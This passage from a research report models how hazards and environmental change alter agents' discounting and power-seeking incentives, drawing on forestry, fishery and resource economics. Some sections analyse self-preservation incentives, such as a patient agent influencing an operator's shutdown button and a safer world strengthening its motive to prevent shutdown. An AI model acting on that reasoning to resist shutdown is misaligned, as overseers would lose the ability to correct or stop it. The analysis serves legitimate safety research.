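A = b + γ × [ (1−λ) × A + λ × κ × A ]

which gives A = b / (1 − γ(1−λ(1−κ))). The agent therefore discounts the advantage by γ(1−λ(1−κ)) per step. For an agent that maximises expected reward, κ can equally be the probability that the advantage survives intact. The table shows the effect for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1.

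| Carry-over κ | Effective discount factor | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.941 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.989 | 91 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 100 |

Even a small loss matters if it recurs often. A change that removes a tenth of the advantage and occurs every ten steps on average halves the agent's horizon. If change makes an advantage more valuable, as it may with cash, κ is above 1. At κ = 1.05, the horizon is 198 steps, about twice as long as in a world without change.

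Forest economists use the term "salvage value" for what an owner can still sell after a disaster. *When and to what extent do risk premia work?* (Price, 2011) examines when a higher discount rate can represent a physical threat to a forest, and treats threats that leave salvage value separately from those that cause total loss. If the owner in the earlier forestry example can sell the timber for half its value after a fire, the best felling age is about 64.5 years. The carry-over formula, which here adds half the hazard to the discount rate, gives 63.7. The two differ slightly because a fire also forces the owner to sell early, which the formula ignores.

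Unlike mortality risk, which gives an agent one effective discount factor for everything it owns, environmental change gives each possession its own factor, so it also affects what the agent gathers. Suppose a specialised machine earns 1 unit per step and has a carry-over of 0.2, while a general-purpose tool earns 0.6 units per step and has a carry-over of 0.9. With γ = 0.99 and no change, the machine is worth 100 units and the tool 60. With a hazard of λ = 0.1 per step, the machine is worth about 11 units and the tool about 30. The agent prefers the tool once the hazard exceeds about 1.1 per cent per step.

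Both possessions lose value, so the agent would give up less to get either than in a stable world. But if it can have only one, change leads it to choose the more flexible one. The literature on power-seeking is mostly about flexible resources, since they help with many goals. An agent in a faster-changing world might therefore gather fewer resources overall, but a larger share of them would be flexible.

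### Gradual drift

An advantage can also lose value gradually as the environment drifts. A customer list goes out of date, demand for a skill falls and a map becomes less accurate. Suppose the advantage keeps a fraction ρ of its value at each step, where ρ is a decay factor and not the discount rate of the previous section. After t steps, each unit of the advantage has a discounted value of (γρ)^t, so the agent's effective discount factor for it is γρ. Losing 1 per cent at every step has the same effect as a 10 per cent hazard with a carry-over of 0.9, and both reduce a horizon of 100 steps to about 50.

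The decay factor ρ measures how much of a location's expected lead over the average reward remains after each step, not how fast the world changes. Suppose the location's reward fluctuates but tends to return to the average. If it is now 0.3 above average and ρ is 0.9, the expected lead after ten steps is about 0.1. The agent should then value that lead as if it faced a 10 per cent risk of dying at each step. If the reward instead moves up or down at random, with no tendency to return, the expected lead stays at 0.3 after any number of steps, however large the movements are. An agent that maximises expected reward and has to stay at the location would then not shorten its horizon.

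*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) gives an example of drift without this return to the average. Suppose the quality of a society's moral values is equally likely to rise or fall in each period. An intervention that raises it by one step then raises its expected level by one step at every later date. An advantage erodes in expectation when conditions tend to return to a level that the agent's choices do not affect. A turbulent world may or may not have this tendency.

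### The same example under different kinds of change

Change can also give an agent a reason to keep options open. In the earlier corridor example, an agent could either enter a nearby state and stay there forever, or walk through a corridor of five states to the best of ten final states. All rewards were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and no change, the corridor is the better choice for 88.9% of goals. The calculations below, which are new to this report and not from Turner and colleagues, add a change that occurs with probability 0.1 per step.

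First suppose that the change is a reset that wipes out the agent's position. By the equivalence above, β = 0.891 replaces γ in the earlier formula, and the share of goals that favour the corridor becomes

1/2 + 0.891⁵ × 9/22 = 0.730

Now suppose the change leaves the agent where it is but draws a new reward for every state. The agent's final aim may stay the same even though different states now serve it. For example, a trader still wants profit when demand moves to another town. After each change, an agent that has reached the ten final states can move at once to the best of them, while an agent in the nearby state has to accept that state's new reward.

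Every goal then favours the corridor, even the one for which it looks worst at the start. For that goal, the nearby state pays 1 and all the others pay 0. At γ = 0.99, the weights on all steps add up to 100, of which 9.2 fall before the first change on average and 90.8 fall after it. The nearby state pays 1 before the change and 1/2 on average afterwards, so it is worth

9.2 × 1 + 90.8 × 1/2 = 54.6

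The corridor and the final states pay nothing before the first change. Of the weight after it, 0.9 falls while the agent is still in the corridor, where the new rewards average 1/2. The other 89.9 falls when it can choose among the ten final states, the best of which pays 10/11 on average. This route is worth

0.9 × 1/2 + 89.9 × 10/11 = 82.2

Any other goal makes the corridor route more attractive, the nearby state less attractive, or both. The margin is wide enough that the corridor would still be better if the agent had to spend one step in its old state after every change before it could switch, since this would lose it less than 4 units. The hazard can also be lower than 10 per cent. At 1 per cent per step, more than 99.9 per cent of goals favour the corridor, and above about 2.5 per cent, all of them do.

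The result depends on the agent being able to choose again after a change. If it must pick one of the ten final states before setting off and can never switch, redrawn rewards average 1/2 on both routes. The time after the first change then adds nothing to the difference between the routes, and the share is 0.730 again. If the agent can choose on arrival but must then stay, it still benefits from any change on the way.

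| What the change does (γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1) | Share of goals that favour the corridor |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no change) | 0.889 |
| Wipes out the agent's position | 0.730 |
| Redraws all rewards; the agent commits to one final state at the start | 0.730 |
| Redraws all rewards; the agent chooses on arrival and then has to stay | about 0.89 |
| Redraws all rewards; the agent can always switch | 1 |

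The same hazard rate can therefore weaken the incentive to keep options open or make it universal. Change that destroys access to options acts like impatience, while change that leaves them available but alters which is best makes having several more valuable. For similar reasons, a financial option is usually worth more when the price of the underlying asset is more volatile.

Real changes often make some of an agent's resources less useful and others more useful. A new version of a program may break an agent's old tools but also create new uses for its computing power. To predict the effect on the agent's incentives, one would need to know how often new versions appear, which of the agent's options remain after each one, and how easily the agent can switch between them.

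### Exogenous nullifying events

Tarsney's longtermism paper makes an argument similar to the reset argument. He compares spending 1 million dollars on public health now with spending it on reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would end civilisation. The second option aims to make an intelligent civilisation more likely to exist a thousand years from now. Its value depends on how long that difference lasts.

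Tarsney uses the term "exogenous nullifying event" for an event that ends the difference an intervention made. A negative event destroys the civilisation that the intervention had saved. A positive event brings a civilisation into existence where there would otherwise have been none, for instance because another intelligent species evolves. After either kind of event, the state of the world no longer depends on whether the intervention succeeded. If such events occur at a constant rate r, the probability that none has occurred by time t is e^(−rt), so they discount the intervention's effects at rate r. This discounting applies whether or not the donor is at risk, or even alive, at the time.

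"Exogenous" here means only that the probability of the event does not depend on which option the donor chooses, so a war that a civilisation starts against itself can count as exogenous. The same condition applies in the reset argument, where the agent cannot affect the hazard.

An advantage can disappear because the agent loses it or because the agent would have obtained it anyway, and the carry-over formula could easily miss the second case. Suppose an agent can buy a key to a room, and access to the room is worth 1 unit per step. At each step there is a 3 per cent chance that someone permanently changes the lock and a 7 per cent chance that someone permanently opens the room to everybody. Either event makes the key useless, so the agent should value it with a hazard of 10 per cent per step. With γ = 0.99, the key is worth about 9 units, compared with 100 if neither event could happen.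 Improvements in the environment can thus weaken the incentive to gather resources as much as growing danger can.

How much this discounting matters depends on what the advantage would be worth without it. In Tarsney's "steady state" model, humanity stays on Earth and the benefit per year is constant. Under his cautious assumptions, spending to reduce the risk of catastrophe is better than spending on public health only if r, the rate of nullifying events, is below about 0.000000012 per year, an average wait of more than 80 million years. With more optimistic assumptions about the effect of the money and the size of the future population, the threshold rises to about 0.006 per year, an average wait of about 170 years.

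His other model assumes that civilisation spreads through space at a constant speed, so the resources it can reach grow roughly with the cube of time. The threshold in this model is 0.000135 per year. Growth also makes the intervention's value far more sensitive to r. When r falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001 per year, the value rises ten-thousandfold, compared with tenfold in the steady state model. In the growth model with r = 0.00001, the benefit per year, weighted by the chance that it still depends on the intervention, peaks after about 300,000 years. The average wait for a nullifying event is 100,000 years, so much of the value comes from the unlikely cases in which the difference lasts much longer than average.

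An agent whose resources keep growing is in a similar position. If its gains grow with the cube of time, doubling the hazard divides the value of starting early by about 16, but only halves the value of a constant income. A hazard that destroys such gains therefore especially discourages long-term expansion. But polynomial growth also gives the agent much more to gain, so expansion may still be worthwhile.

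### Change and the power-seeking theorems

No published theorem appears to extend the POWER results to changing environments. Thorstad notes that most power-seeking theorems build on Turner and colleagues' model, with a 2015 paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares as the exception. The Turner model is a standard Markov decision process, so it has no drift. Turner and colleagues list partial observability, imperfect policies and environments that are only approximately symmetric as topics for future work, but not environmental change. They also warn that irregular randomness in how an environment behaves can make it hard to meet the symmetry condition of their main average-reward theorem.

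One can bring some kinds of change into the existing model by including the current conditions in the state. In the earlier example of two doors, the left door led to a room with one final state beyond it, and the right door to a room with two. Suppose the weather alternates at random between wet and dry. The routes stay the same, but each room and final state can have a different reward in each kind of weather. The earlier pairing of goals still works if we swap the rewards of matching places on the left and right separately for wet and dry weather. For most reward functions, in Turner and colleagues' sense, the right door is therefore at least as likely to be optimal, at every discount factor and however quickly the weather changes. (This is an application of their theorem that they do not discuss.)

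The pairing fails if change affects the two sides differently, for example if wet weather floods only the rooms on the right. The extended theorem also does not establish how strong the tendency is. As the corridor example shows, the share of goals that favour the larger set of options can rise or fall a great deal as the hazard changes.

In his paper on artificial agents and power, Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict the behaviour of future agents if they have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Such power would presumably survive most changes in the environment, so its carry-over would be close to 1. If so, environmental change would weaken the incentive to seek power least in the cases that worry people most, although it could still discourage the smaller, more fragile gains that an agent might need first.

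All these results assume that the agent anticipates change. In much research on learning in changing environments, agents have a different task. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) models change as a sequence of decision processes, each with its own rewards and transition probabilities. At each step, the learner's target is the policy that would earn the highest long-run average reward if the current process never changed.

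An agent that hit this target perfectly would therefore plan as patiently in a changing world as in a stable one. Suppose it can begin a resource-gathering project that takes 20 steps to complete, and each step brings a 10 per cent chance of a change that wipes out its progress. It would start such projects as often as it would in a stable world, but would finish only about one in eight of them.

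## Risks the agent can reduce, and risks that come with power

The effective discount factor β = γ(1−λ) describes a hazard that the agent cannot affect and that is the same for every option. Many hazards, however, depend on what the agent does or owns. A shopkeeper can install sprinklers to reduce fire damage, and a jewellery shop attracts more burglars than a button shop. With hazards like these, a more dangerous world can give the agent a new reason to seek control, or make it avoid options that it would want in a safe world.

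### Working to remove a hazard

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step until an event ends its reward for good. The event strikes with probability λ = 0.1 per step. The agent can ignore the danger, or it can first work for m steps without pay to remove the hazard permanently. It still faces the hazard during that work. Ignoring the danger is worth 1/(1−β), and removing it is worth

β^m / (1−γ)

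because the agent gets the safe stream of reward, worth 1/(1−γ), only if it survives the m steps, and it has to wait m steps for it.

At γ = 0.99, the safe stream is worth 100 units and the unsafe one 9.2, and the agent accepts up to 20 unpaid steps. At γ = 0.9, the streams are worth 10 and 5.3 units, and it accepts only 3. (The example follows from the definitions and does not come from the power-seeking literature.)

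The patient agent has a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 steps of work, and its effective horizon is about 9 steps. It still does the work because success restores its original horizon of 100 steps. An agent in a safe world with a discount factor of 0.891 would work without reward for 20 steps only if its reward afterwards were about ten times as high. The argument's second premise, that a hazard acts like impatience, therefore fails for hazards the agent can remove.

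The result also holds for every goal that gives the agent a steady positive reward, and nothing after the event. If the agent receives a reward of M per step instead of 1, M multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the same number of steps without reward is justified. The table shows how that number depends on patience and the hazard.

| Discount factor γ | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 |
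|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 34 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 346 | 216 | 43 | 8 |

More patient agents accept more work at every hazard rate in the table. A higher hazard rate gives the agent more to gain from safety, but also makes it less likely to survive long enough to finish the work. At γ = 0.99, the work it accepts peaks at 36 steps, when the hazard is about 2 per cent per step.

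Protection often has a running cost instead, such as a guard's wages. Suppose the agent can halve a hazard of 10 per cent by giving up a fixed fraction of its reward at every step. The most it will give up is 45 per cent at γ = 0.99, 24 per cent at γ = 0.9 and less than 5 per cent at γ = 0.5.

Whether such spending amounts to power-seeking depends on where the danger comes from. Protecting against fire may require only sprinklers, but protecting against a competitor, or an operator who might press a shutdown button, requires influence over others. Thornley's patient agents give up something to influence the button for much the same reason. A patient agent in a dangerous world therefore has a reason to control the danger that it would not have in a safe world.

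### Several dangers at once

Removing one hazard is worth less if another remains. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.99 faces a second hazard that it cannot reduce. It will now work for at most 14 steps to remove the first hazard of 10 per cent per step if the second is 1 per cent per step, 5 steps if the second is 5 per cent, and 2 steps if it is 10 per cent.

Impatience has the same effect, because a discount factor works like a hazard that nobody can remove. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 changes the agent's willingness to protect itself exactly as much as adding a fixed hazard of about 9.1 per cent. The second premise therefore still holds for danger that the agent cannot affect, and this danger weakens its incentive to control the rest.

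Health economists study this interaction under the name of competing risks. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argue that evaluations of a health programme can seriously underestimate its effect if they count only the disease it targets. An earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (1997), gives the reasoning most clearly. Nobody can die twice, so people do not waste resources on preventing a cause of death that would come later than another. If one disease will kill a person at 70 and a second would do so at 75, the person gains nothing by delaying only the second. A programme that removes the first therefore gives the person a reason to guard against the second.

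Dow and colleagues find evidence of such effects between biologically unrelated causes of death in data from the United Nations' Expanded Program on Immunization. This fits their account, but a vaccination programme might also improve other care by bringing families into contact with clinics.

They also infer that people tend to even out the risks from different causes. *A Theory of Health Investment Under Competing Mortality Risks* (Chang, 2002) accepts this if the dates of death are certain but not if they are random. With constant hazards, life expectancy is 1 divided by the sum of the hazards, so reducing any hazard raises it. If the hazards are 10 and 1 per cent a year, life expectancy is 9.1 years. Halving the larger hazard raises it to 16.7 years, while halving the smaller one raises it to only 9.5.

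In one of Chang's examples, each hazard is inversely proportional to what the person spends on reducing it. The best plan then keeps the ratio of spending to remaining hazard the same for every cause. If one hazard would be four times as large as another at equal spending, the person spends twice as much on reducing it, and it remains twice as large.

Chang also shows that cheaper protection against one danger may reduce spending on protection against others. Money spent on safety is not available for anything else, so a longer life may also be a poorer one. Spending on every protection is sure to rise only if each protection raises the return to the others enough to outweigh this cost.

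The agent in the example has no such budget problem, because it only chooses whether to do one piece of work. Removing a hazard is worth more to it when its other hazards are smaller. If a second hazard of 10 per cent disappears, the agent will accept 20 steps of work, instead of 2, to remove the first. If the first hazard is the chance that people will shut the agent down, making its world safer in every other way strengthens its incentive to prevent the shutdown.

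### Holdings that lower the risk

In the examples so far, the agent acquires safety separately from its other holdings. Sometimes the holdings themselves protect the agent, as when a large fish population survives a disease that would wipe out a small one. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011) analyse this case with a fishery model in *Optimal management with potential regime shifts*.

The manager earns a constant net price p per fish and discounts later income at a rate r per year. A stock of size s grows by G(s) per year before any harvest. Without any threat, the best stock to maintain satisfies G′(s) = r, where G′(s) is the rate at which yearly growth changes with the stock. At that size, the extra yearly growth from leaving one more fish in the water is worth as much as the yearly interest on the money from selling it. If G(s) = s(1−s), where 1 is the largest stock the water can support,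 the best stock at r = 5 per cent is 0.475.

A regime shift, meaning a sudden and lasting change in how the system works, may then occur. Either the whole stock dies, or the fish survive but grow more slowly from then on. The yearly hazard λ is either fixed or falls as the stock rises. If V₂(s) is the value of owning a stock s after the shift, the best stock before it satisfies

G′(s) = r + λ × (1 − V₂′(s)/p) + λ′(s)/(r+λ) × (G(s) − r × V₂(s)/p)

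The first two terms match the carry-over formula of the previous section. The ratio V₂′(s)/p corresponds to κ because it is the share of a fish's value that survives the shift. If the stock collapses, the ratio is zero and the manager adds the whole hazard to the discount rate. If growth only slows, the manager wants a smaller stock afterwards and immediately sells the surplus at the usual price. An extra fish therefore keeps its full value, so the ratio is 1 and the hazard adds nothing to the discount rate. The shift may still greatly reduce the manager's future income, but holding one more or one fewer fish does not change that loss.

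The last term covers the manager's influence on the hazard. If a larger stock makes the shift less likely, this term lowers the right-hand side, so the manager keeps more fish. The table applies the formula to the example, using a fixed hazard of 10 per cent a year and a variable hazard of 0.2 × (1−s), where s is the stock. The variable hazard is 10.5 per cent at a stock of 0.475. After the shift to slower growth, the water can support a stock of only 0.75.

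| Effect of the shift | Best stock, fixed hazard | Best stock, hazard falls as the stock rises |
|---|---|---|
| Stock collapses | 0.425 | 0.625 |
| Growth slows | 0.475 | 0.512 |

Without any threat, the best stock is 0.475. The fixed risk of collapse lowers it, as the original argument about danger predicts, while the two variable hazards raise it. Polasky and colleagues prove that with slower growth and a variable hazard, the best stock is always higher than it would be without a threat. With collapse and a variable hazard, it could have been higher or lower, because the risk of losing the fish is a reason to sell them, but they also give protection.

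The balance between the reasons to accumulate and to sell depends on the owner's patience. If the hazard is 10 per cent at the stock that would be best without a threat, the two reasons cancel when an extra tenth of the maximum stock lowers the hazard by about 0.6 percentage points. This threshold is 0.44 points at a discount rate of 1 per cent and 1.25 points at 20 per cent. A patient owner may therefore respond to danger by accumulating even when a larger stock gives only weak protection, while an impatient owner with the same protection would sell.

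The loss after the event also matters more once the manager can affect the hazard. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation*, use the term "extinction penalty" for the benefits lost when a species dies out, and study how it leads to more cautious use of a resource. In the fishery formula, a fixed penalty lowers V₂ by the same amount for every stock, which leaves V₂′ unchanged, so under a fixed hazard the penalty has no effect on the best stock. With the variable hazard, a penalty worth four years of harvest raises the best stock from 0.625 to about 0.68.

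De Zeeuw and Zemel (2011) find in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* that the risk of a regime shift makes a polluter more prudent. They trace the ambiguous results of similar models to how those models describe the damage.

Even when an agent can reduce a risk, greater uncertainty does not always make it more cautious. Polasky and colleagues cite work by Brozović and Schlenker on an ecosystem that random shocks can push over an unknown threshold. As the shocks become more variable, the manager at first takes more care, but when they become very variable, the manager takes less because care reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. The number of unpaid steps in the first table rises and falls for a similar reason.

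The fishery model makes simplifications that affect its results. The price is constant, the shift happens only once, and the manager knows the hazard from the start. If fish became scarce and expensive after the shift, V₂′(s)/p could exceed 1, and even a fixed hazard would be a reason to hold more fish. The model also has only one manager, so it cannot show whether holding more of a resource provokes others to take it.

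### Holdings that raise the risk

The sign of λ′ in the formula is an assumption. A larger stock of cash or weapons may attract thieves and rivals, and a more capable machine may worry its operators more. If the hazard in the fishery example were 0.2 × s instead of 0.2 × (1−s), the risk of collapse at a stock of 0.475 would be 9.5 per cent, close to its earlier value, but the best stock would fall from 0.625 to about 0.26. This reversal applies the formula to a case that Polasky and colleagues exclude. Two owners who face similar levels of danger may therefore respond in opposite ways, one by building up reserves and the other by running them down.

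The same happens in forestry if the risk of fire depends on the age of the trees. *The effects of the risk of fire on the optimal rotation of a forest* (Reed, 1984) shows that fires that occur at a constant rate and destroy everything have the same effect on the best felling age as a higher discount rate. In the previous section's forestry example, a constant risk of 1 per cent a year lowered that age from about 80 years to about 53.

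Now suppose trees are safe until they are 50 and then face a 2 per cent risk of fire each year. The owner fells them at 50, just as the danger begins. If the 2 per cent risk instead falls on trees under 50 and older trees are safe, the owner keeps them until about 89, longer than in a world without fire. Trees that have come through the dangerous years are now secure, and replanting would mean starting those years again. (The calculation uses Reed's assumption that fire destroys the whole stand, but the two age patterns are not his.)

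The effect of danger on an agent that gathers resources depends on whether it falls mostly on agents that are still building up or on those that have already succeeded. Danger during the build-up discourages agents from starting, but it gives those that succeed a strong reason to keep what they have. If the danger comes mostly after success, agents have reason to stop before that point or to use their resources early.

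Investing can temporarily raise the hazard. Reed and Apaloo model the thinning of young trees, which people believe makes fire more likely for a while, and weigh this extra risk against the benefit. In *Optimal investment in the protection of a vulnerable biological resource* (1989), Reed assumes that the hazard depends on the asset's age and on accumulated "protection capital". This capital wears out and each further unit helps less, so protection is a continuing expense. The example at the start of this section leaves out both features, since m steps of work remove the hazard permanently.

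### When only the holder of options is in danger

A one-sided hazard can strongly affect the theorems' central claim, as the corridor example shows. That example has one nearby state and ten final states beyond a five-step corridor. Suppose the nearby state is now safe, but an agent in the corridor or any final state has a 0.1 probability per step of an event that leaves it with nothing for ever.

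With γ = 0.99, only 9.2 of the 100 units of weight fall before the event on average, whereas the quiet nearby state gives its reward over all 100. The share of goals that favour the ten options is therefore

9.2/100 × 0.730 = 0.067

where 0.730 is the share from the previous section for a hazard that affects both routes equally. The next table compares the three cases at different discount factors.

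| Discount factor γ | No hazard | Same hazard on both routes | Hazard only on the route to ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.508 | 0.461 |
| 0.9 | 0.742 | 0.643 | 0.338 |
| 0.99 | 0.889 | 0.730 | 0.067 |
| 0.999 | 0.907 | 0.740 | 0.007 |

Patience makes agents more inclined to choose the ten options in the first two columns, but less inclined to in the last, because a patient agent has more to lose from a permanent disaster. The first premise, that patience strengthens power-seeking, is therefore false in the last column. Turner and colleagues' symmetry argument cannot rule this out, since relabelling states never turns a safe state into a dangerous one.

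Some of these goals can favour the final states again if the agent is able to remove the hazard after it arrives. If doing so takes five further steps without reward, the share at γ = 0.99 rises from 0.067 to 0.31. It stays below one half because the agent still has to survive the corridor and those five steps. More goals favour going there and making it safe if the route is less dangerous than the destination.

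### The value assigned to death

These shares assume that the agent receives nothing after the event. If it instead receives D units per step, then at γ = 0.99 about 90.8 of the 100 units of weight have the value D, and the share becomes 0.067 + 0.908 × D.

| Reward per step after the event | Share of goals that favour the ten options |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 |
| 0.25 | 0.294 |
| 0.5 | 0.521 |
| Same as in the quiet state | 0.730 |
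| 1 | 0.975 |

The probability of the event is the same in every row. Most goals favour the quiet state if D is below about 0.48 and the ten options if D is above that. If the event only sends the agent to the quiet state, the agent loses little by taking the risk, and the same share of goals favours the ten options as when both routes carry an equal hazard.

Anyone who models death therefore has to give it a value, and can easily do so by accident. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study AIXI, an uncomputable mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. In AIXI's predictions, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no more actions. They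 prove that such an agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step, even if nobody wrote that value into the agent.

This makes behaviour depend on where the rewards lie relative to zero. If an agent cannot die, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change its behaviour, because the value of every option changes equally. If it can die, the implicit reward for death stays at 0 while the other rewards shift. In Martin and colleagues' analysis, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever it can.

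For example, an agent that earns 0.3 per step at γ = 0.99 expects 30 units of discounted reward from staying alive and none from dying. If someone subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −70 and dying is still worth 0. The proofs depend only on whether the rewards are positive or negative, so impatience can change how much the agent would give up to get the outcome it prefers, but not which outcome it prefers.

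The same subtraction moves the corridor example from the first row of the table to the last, and the share of goals that favour the dangerous route rises from 0.067 to 0.975. Hardly any of these goals favour it because of the ten options, since the share would still be 0.954 if the corridor led to a single final state. An observer who saw these agents head for the larger set of options could easily think they wanted power when they actually preferred the danger.

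Martin and colleagues suggest that a designer could use this dependence as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself would be a serious design problem. A further difficulty, from the work on hazards, is that such an agent would also try to remove anything that kept it alive.

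### Survival as evidence of safety

An agent that does not know its chance of dying has to estimate it, but it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues compare AIXI's belief in the true, risky environment with its belief in an otherwise identical safe one. Each time the agent survives a step on which it might have died, its belief in the risky environment falls relative to its belief in the safe one. Along the course of action it actually takes, its estimate of the chance of dying tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

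This is a stronger form of the earlier result that an agent becomes more patient as it survives, and it also affects how much the agent will spend on protection. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 thinks it equally likely that the hazard is 10 per cent per step and that there is none. If it must choose between protecting itself now and never doing so, it accepts up to 13 unpaid steps to make sure of its safety. After it has survived 20 steps, the probability it gives to the hazard has fallen to 11 per cent, and it accepts only 5. (These numbers apply Bayes' rule to the example at the start of the section.)

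The agent's reasoning is sound, because agents in the safe world are much more likely to survive 20 steps. But if it is actually in the dangerous world, its willingness to protect itself falls even though the danger hasn't. Survival also makes it value distant reward more, so it may begin long projects that it would have rejected at the start. In a risky world, agents that have survived a long time by luck would therefore plan further ahead than the risk justifies.

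The estimate falls to zero only for the actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues describe an environment where one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience is the same whether or not the fall would kill it, and it can keep believing that the fall is deadly.

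## Whether insecurity makes owners gather less or take sooner

According to the argument, a fast-changing world weakens the incentive to gather options and resources. A farmer who expects to lose a field next year has little reason to improve its soil, but good reason to cut down and sell any timber on it now. Insecurity can therefore lead people to build up less for later and to take what is already there sooner.

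Gathering less and taking sooner both result from comparing a reward now with the discounted value of a later one. Suppose an agent can spend 10 units now to receive 15 units five steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 14.3 units now, so the agent invests. A hazard of 10 per cent per step lowers that value to 8.4 units, so the agent keeps its 10. Now suppose the agent owns something it can sell for 10 units today or 15 units in five steps. The values are the same as before, so the agent waits if there is no hazard and sells immediately if there is.

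Whether haste amounts to more power-seeking depends on who controls the resource. An owner who sells timber early because they might lose it has less to use later. But if the timber stands on land that nobody controls, the same risk leads an agent to seize it sooner.

### Extraction under the threat of expropriation

Economists have studied this kind of haste mostly in oil and minerals. Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012), in *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources*, trace the conventional view to a 1975 paper by Ngo Van Long. In that paper, a government may nationalise an owner's resource at an unknown date. The owner would then lose whatever is still in the ground, and so extracts faster than a secure owner would.

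As an illustration (the numbers are not Long's), suppose extraction costs nothing and an owner who sells q barrels in a year earns √q, because selling more lowers the price. The last barrel sold in year t then adds revenue in proportion to 1/√q_t. Under the best plan, this revenue has the same discounted value in every year, so β^t/√q_t is constant and yearly sales shrink by a factor of β². The owner therefore extracts a share 1−β² of the remaining oil each year. With γ = 0.95, this share is about 10 per cent without any risk and 27 per cent with a 10 per cent yearly risk of expropriation. After five years, the secure owner has 60 per cent of the oil left, while the insecure owner, if not yet expropriated, has 21 per cent.

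Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini describe the evidence for this view as mixed. They model a resource shared by several firms, where expropriation excludes some firms but nobody knows which ones it will be. Suppose, for example, that two firms will divide equally whatever remains next year. If the government first excludes one at random, each firm has an even chance of getting everything, so its expected share is still one half. The risk gives neither firm an extra reason to extract now, because the survivor gains what the other loses, as with a fair annuity.

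A resource can also lose its value while its owner keeps it, for instance when a new technology makes it unnecessary. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, show that in a large class of cases, uncertainty about when the technology will arrive speeds up early depletion if the initial stock is small but increases conservation if the stock is large.

### When taking also needs investment

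Long's owner can sell the resource without first buying anything, but oil companies need wells, pumps and pipelines. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, treat the threat of expropriation as a form of discounting. The threat makes companies with equipment in place pump faster, because they may lose the oil they leave behind. It also discourages companies from investing in new equipment, and with less equipment, pumping costs more in later years. Bohn and Deacon credit the underlying point to Farzin, who showed in 1985 that a higher discount rate can slow extraction if the process needs enough capital.

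The next example shows both outcomes. Each rig pumps one unit of oil a year until the field is empty, the price never changes, and the owner decides at the start how many rigs to buy. Let c be the cost of a rig, measured in years of its output, and δ the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. The best number of rigs empties the field after T years, where

1 − (1 + δT) × e^(−δT) = cδ

The left side, divided by δ, is what one more rig adds to the value of the oil. The table uses a discount rate of 5 per cent a year.

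| Cost of a rig, in years of its output | Years to empty the field, no risk | Years to empty the field, 10% yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 21.9 | 25.9 |
| 7 | 24.7 | the owner never drills |

Insecurity speeds up extraction when rigs are cheap but slows it when a rig costs six years of output. If a rig costs seven years of output, insecurity stops extraction altogether, because even a rig that pumped forever would be worth only 6.7 years of output to an owner who discounts at 15 per cent.

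Bohn and Deacon test the theory across countries. They first estimate how the share of output that a country invests varies with its income, schooling, trade, political system and record of unrest. They use the part of this estimate that comes from the political system and unrest as their index of ownership security. Parliamentary democracies, for example, invest 8.5 percentage points more of their output than otherwise similar monarchies, a large difference given that the average country invests 16 per cent. They then relate the index to the use of oil and forests.

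| Outcome | Observations | Difference associated with one standard deviation more security |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | 3,225 | 4.3 percentage points more of output |
| Oil wells drilled per year | 643 | 46 per cent more |
| Oil production relative to known reserves | 687 | 25 per cent more |
| Five-year change in forest stock | 71 | 2.3 percentage points higher |

The pattern fits the theory. Where ownership is insecure, forests shrink faster but countries extract oil more slowly. Clearing a forest takes little equipment, while extracting oil takes a great deal.

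The evidence for cause and effect is weaker. The index differs widely between countries but changes little within each one, so any lasting difference between safe and risky countries could explain the results. When Bohn and Deacon compare each country only with itself over time, the index is no longer significantly related to drilling or production. The forest estimate halves and is no longer significant under a method that gives less weight to extreme cases.

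Some results also suggest the haste that Long's theory predicts. In separate estimates for 25 countries, the index is significant in seven. Production rises with security in four of these, but with risk in Iran, Iraq and Oman, where security was low on average and changed a lot. Bohn and Deacon suggest that short-run considerations dominated in those three, meaning that companies hurried to sell what they could already pump. Production was also faster in countries with more frequent assassinations and guerrilla warfare, but slower under less secure types of government. Bohn and Deacon suggest that the type of government indicates the risk to equipment, while violent events indicate the risk to reserves. This would reconcile the two findings, but they proposed it after seeing the results and accept that other explanations are possible.

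The theory implies that insecurity may discourage a potential power-seeker from starting to build the means to act, but may lead one that already has those means to use them sooner.

### Land that a village can reassign

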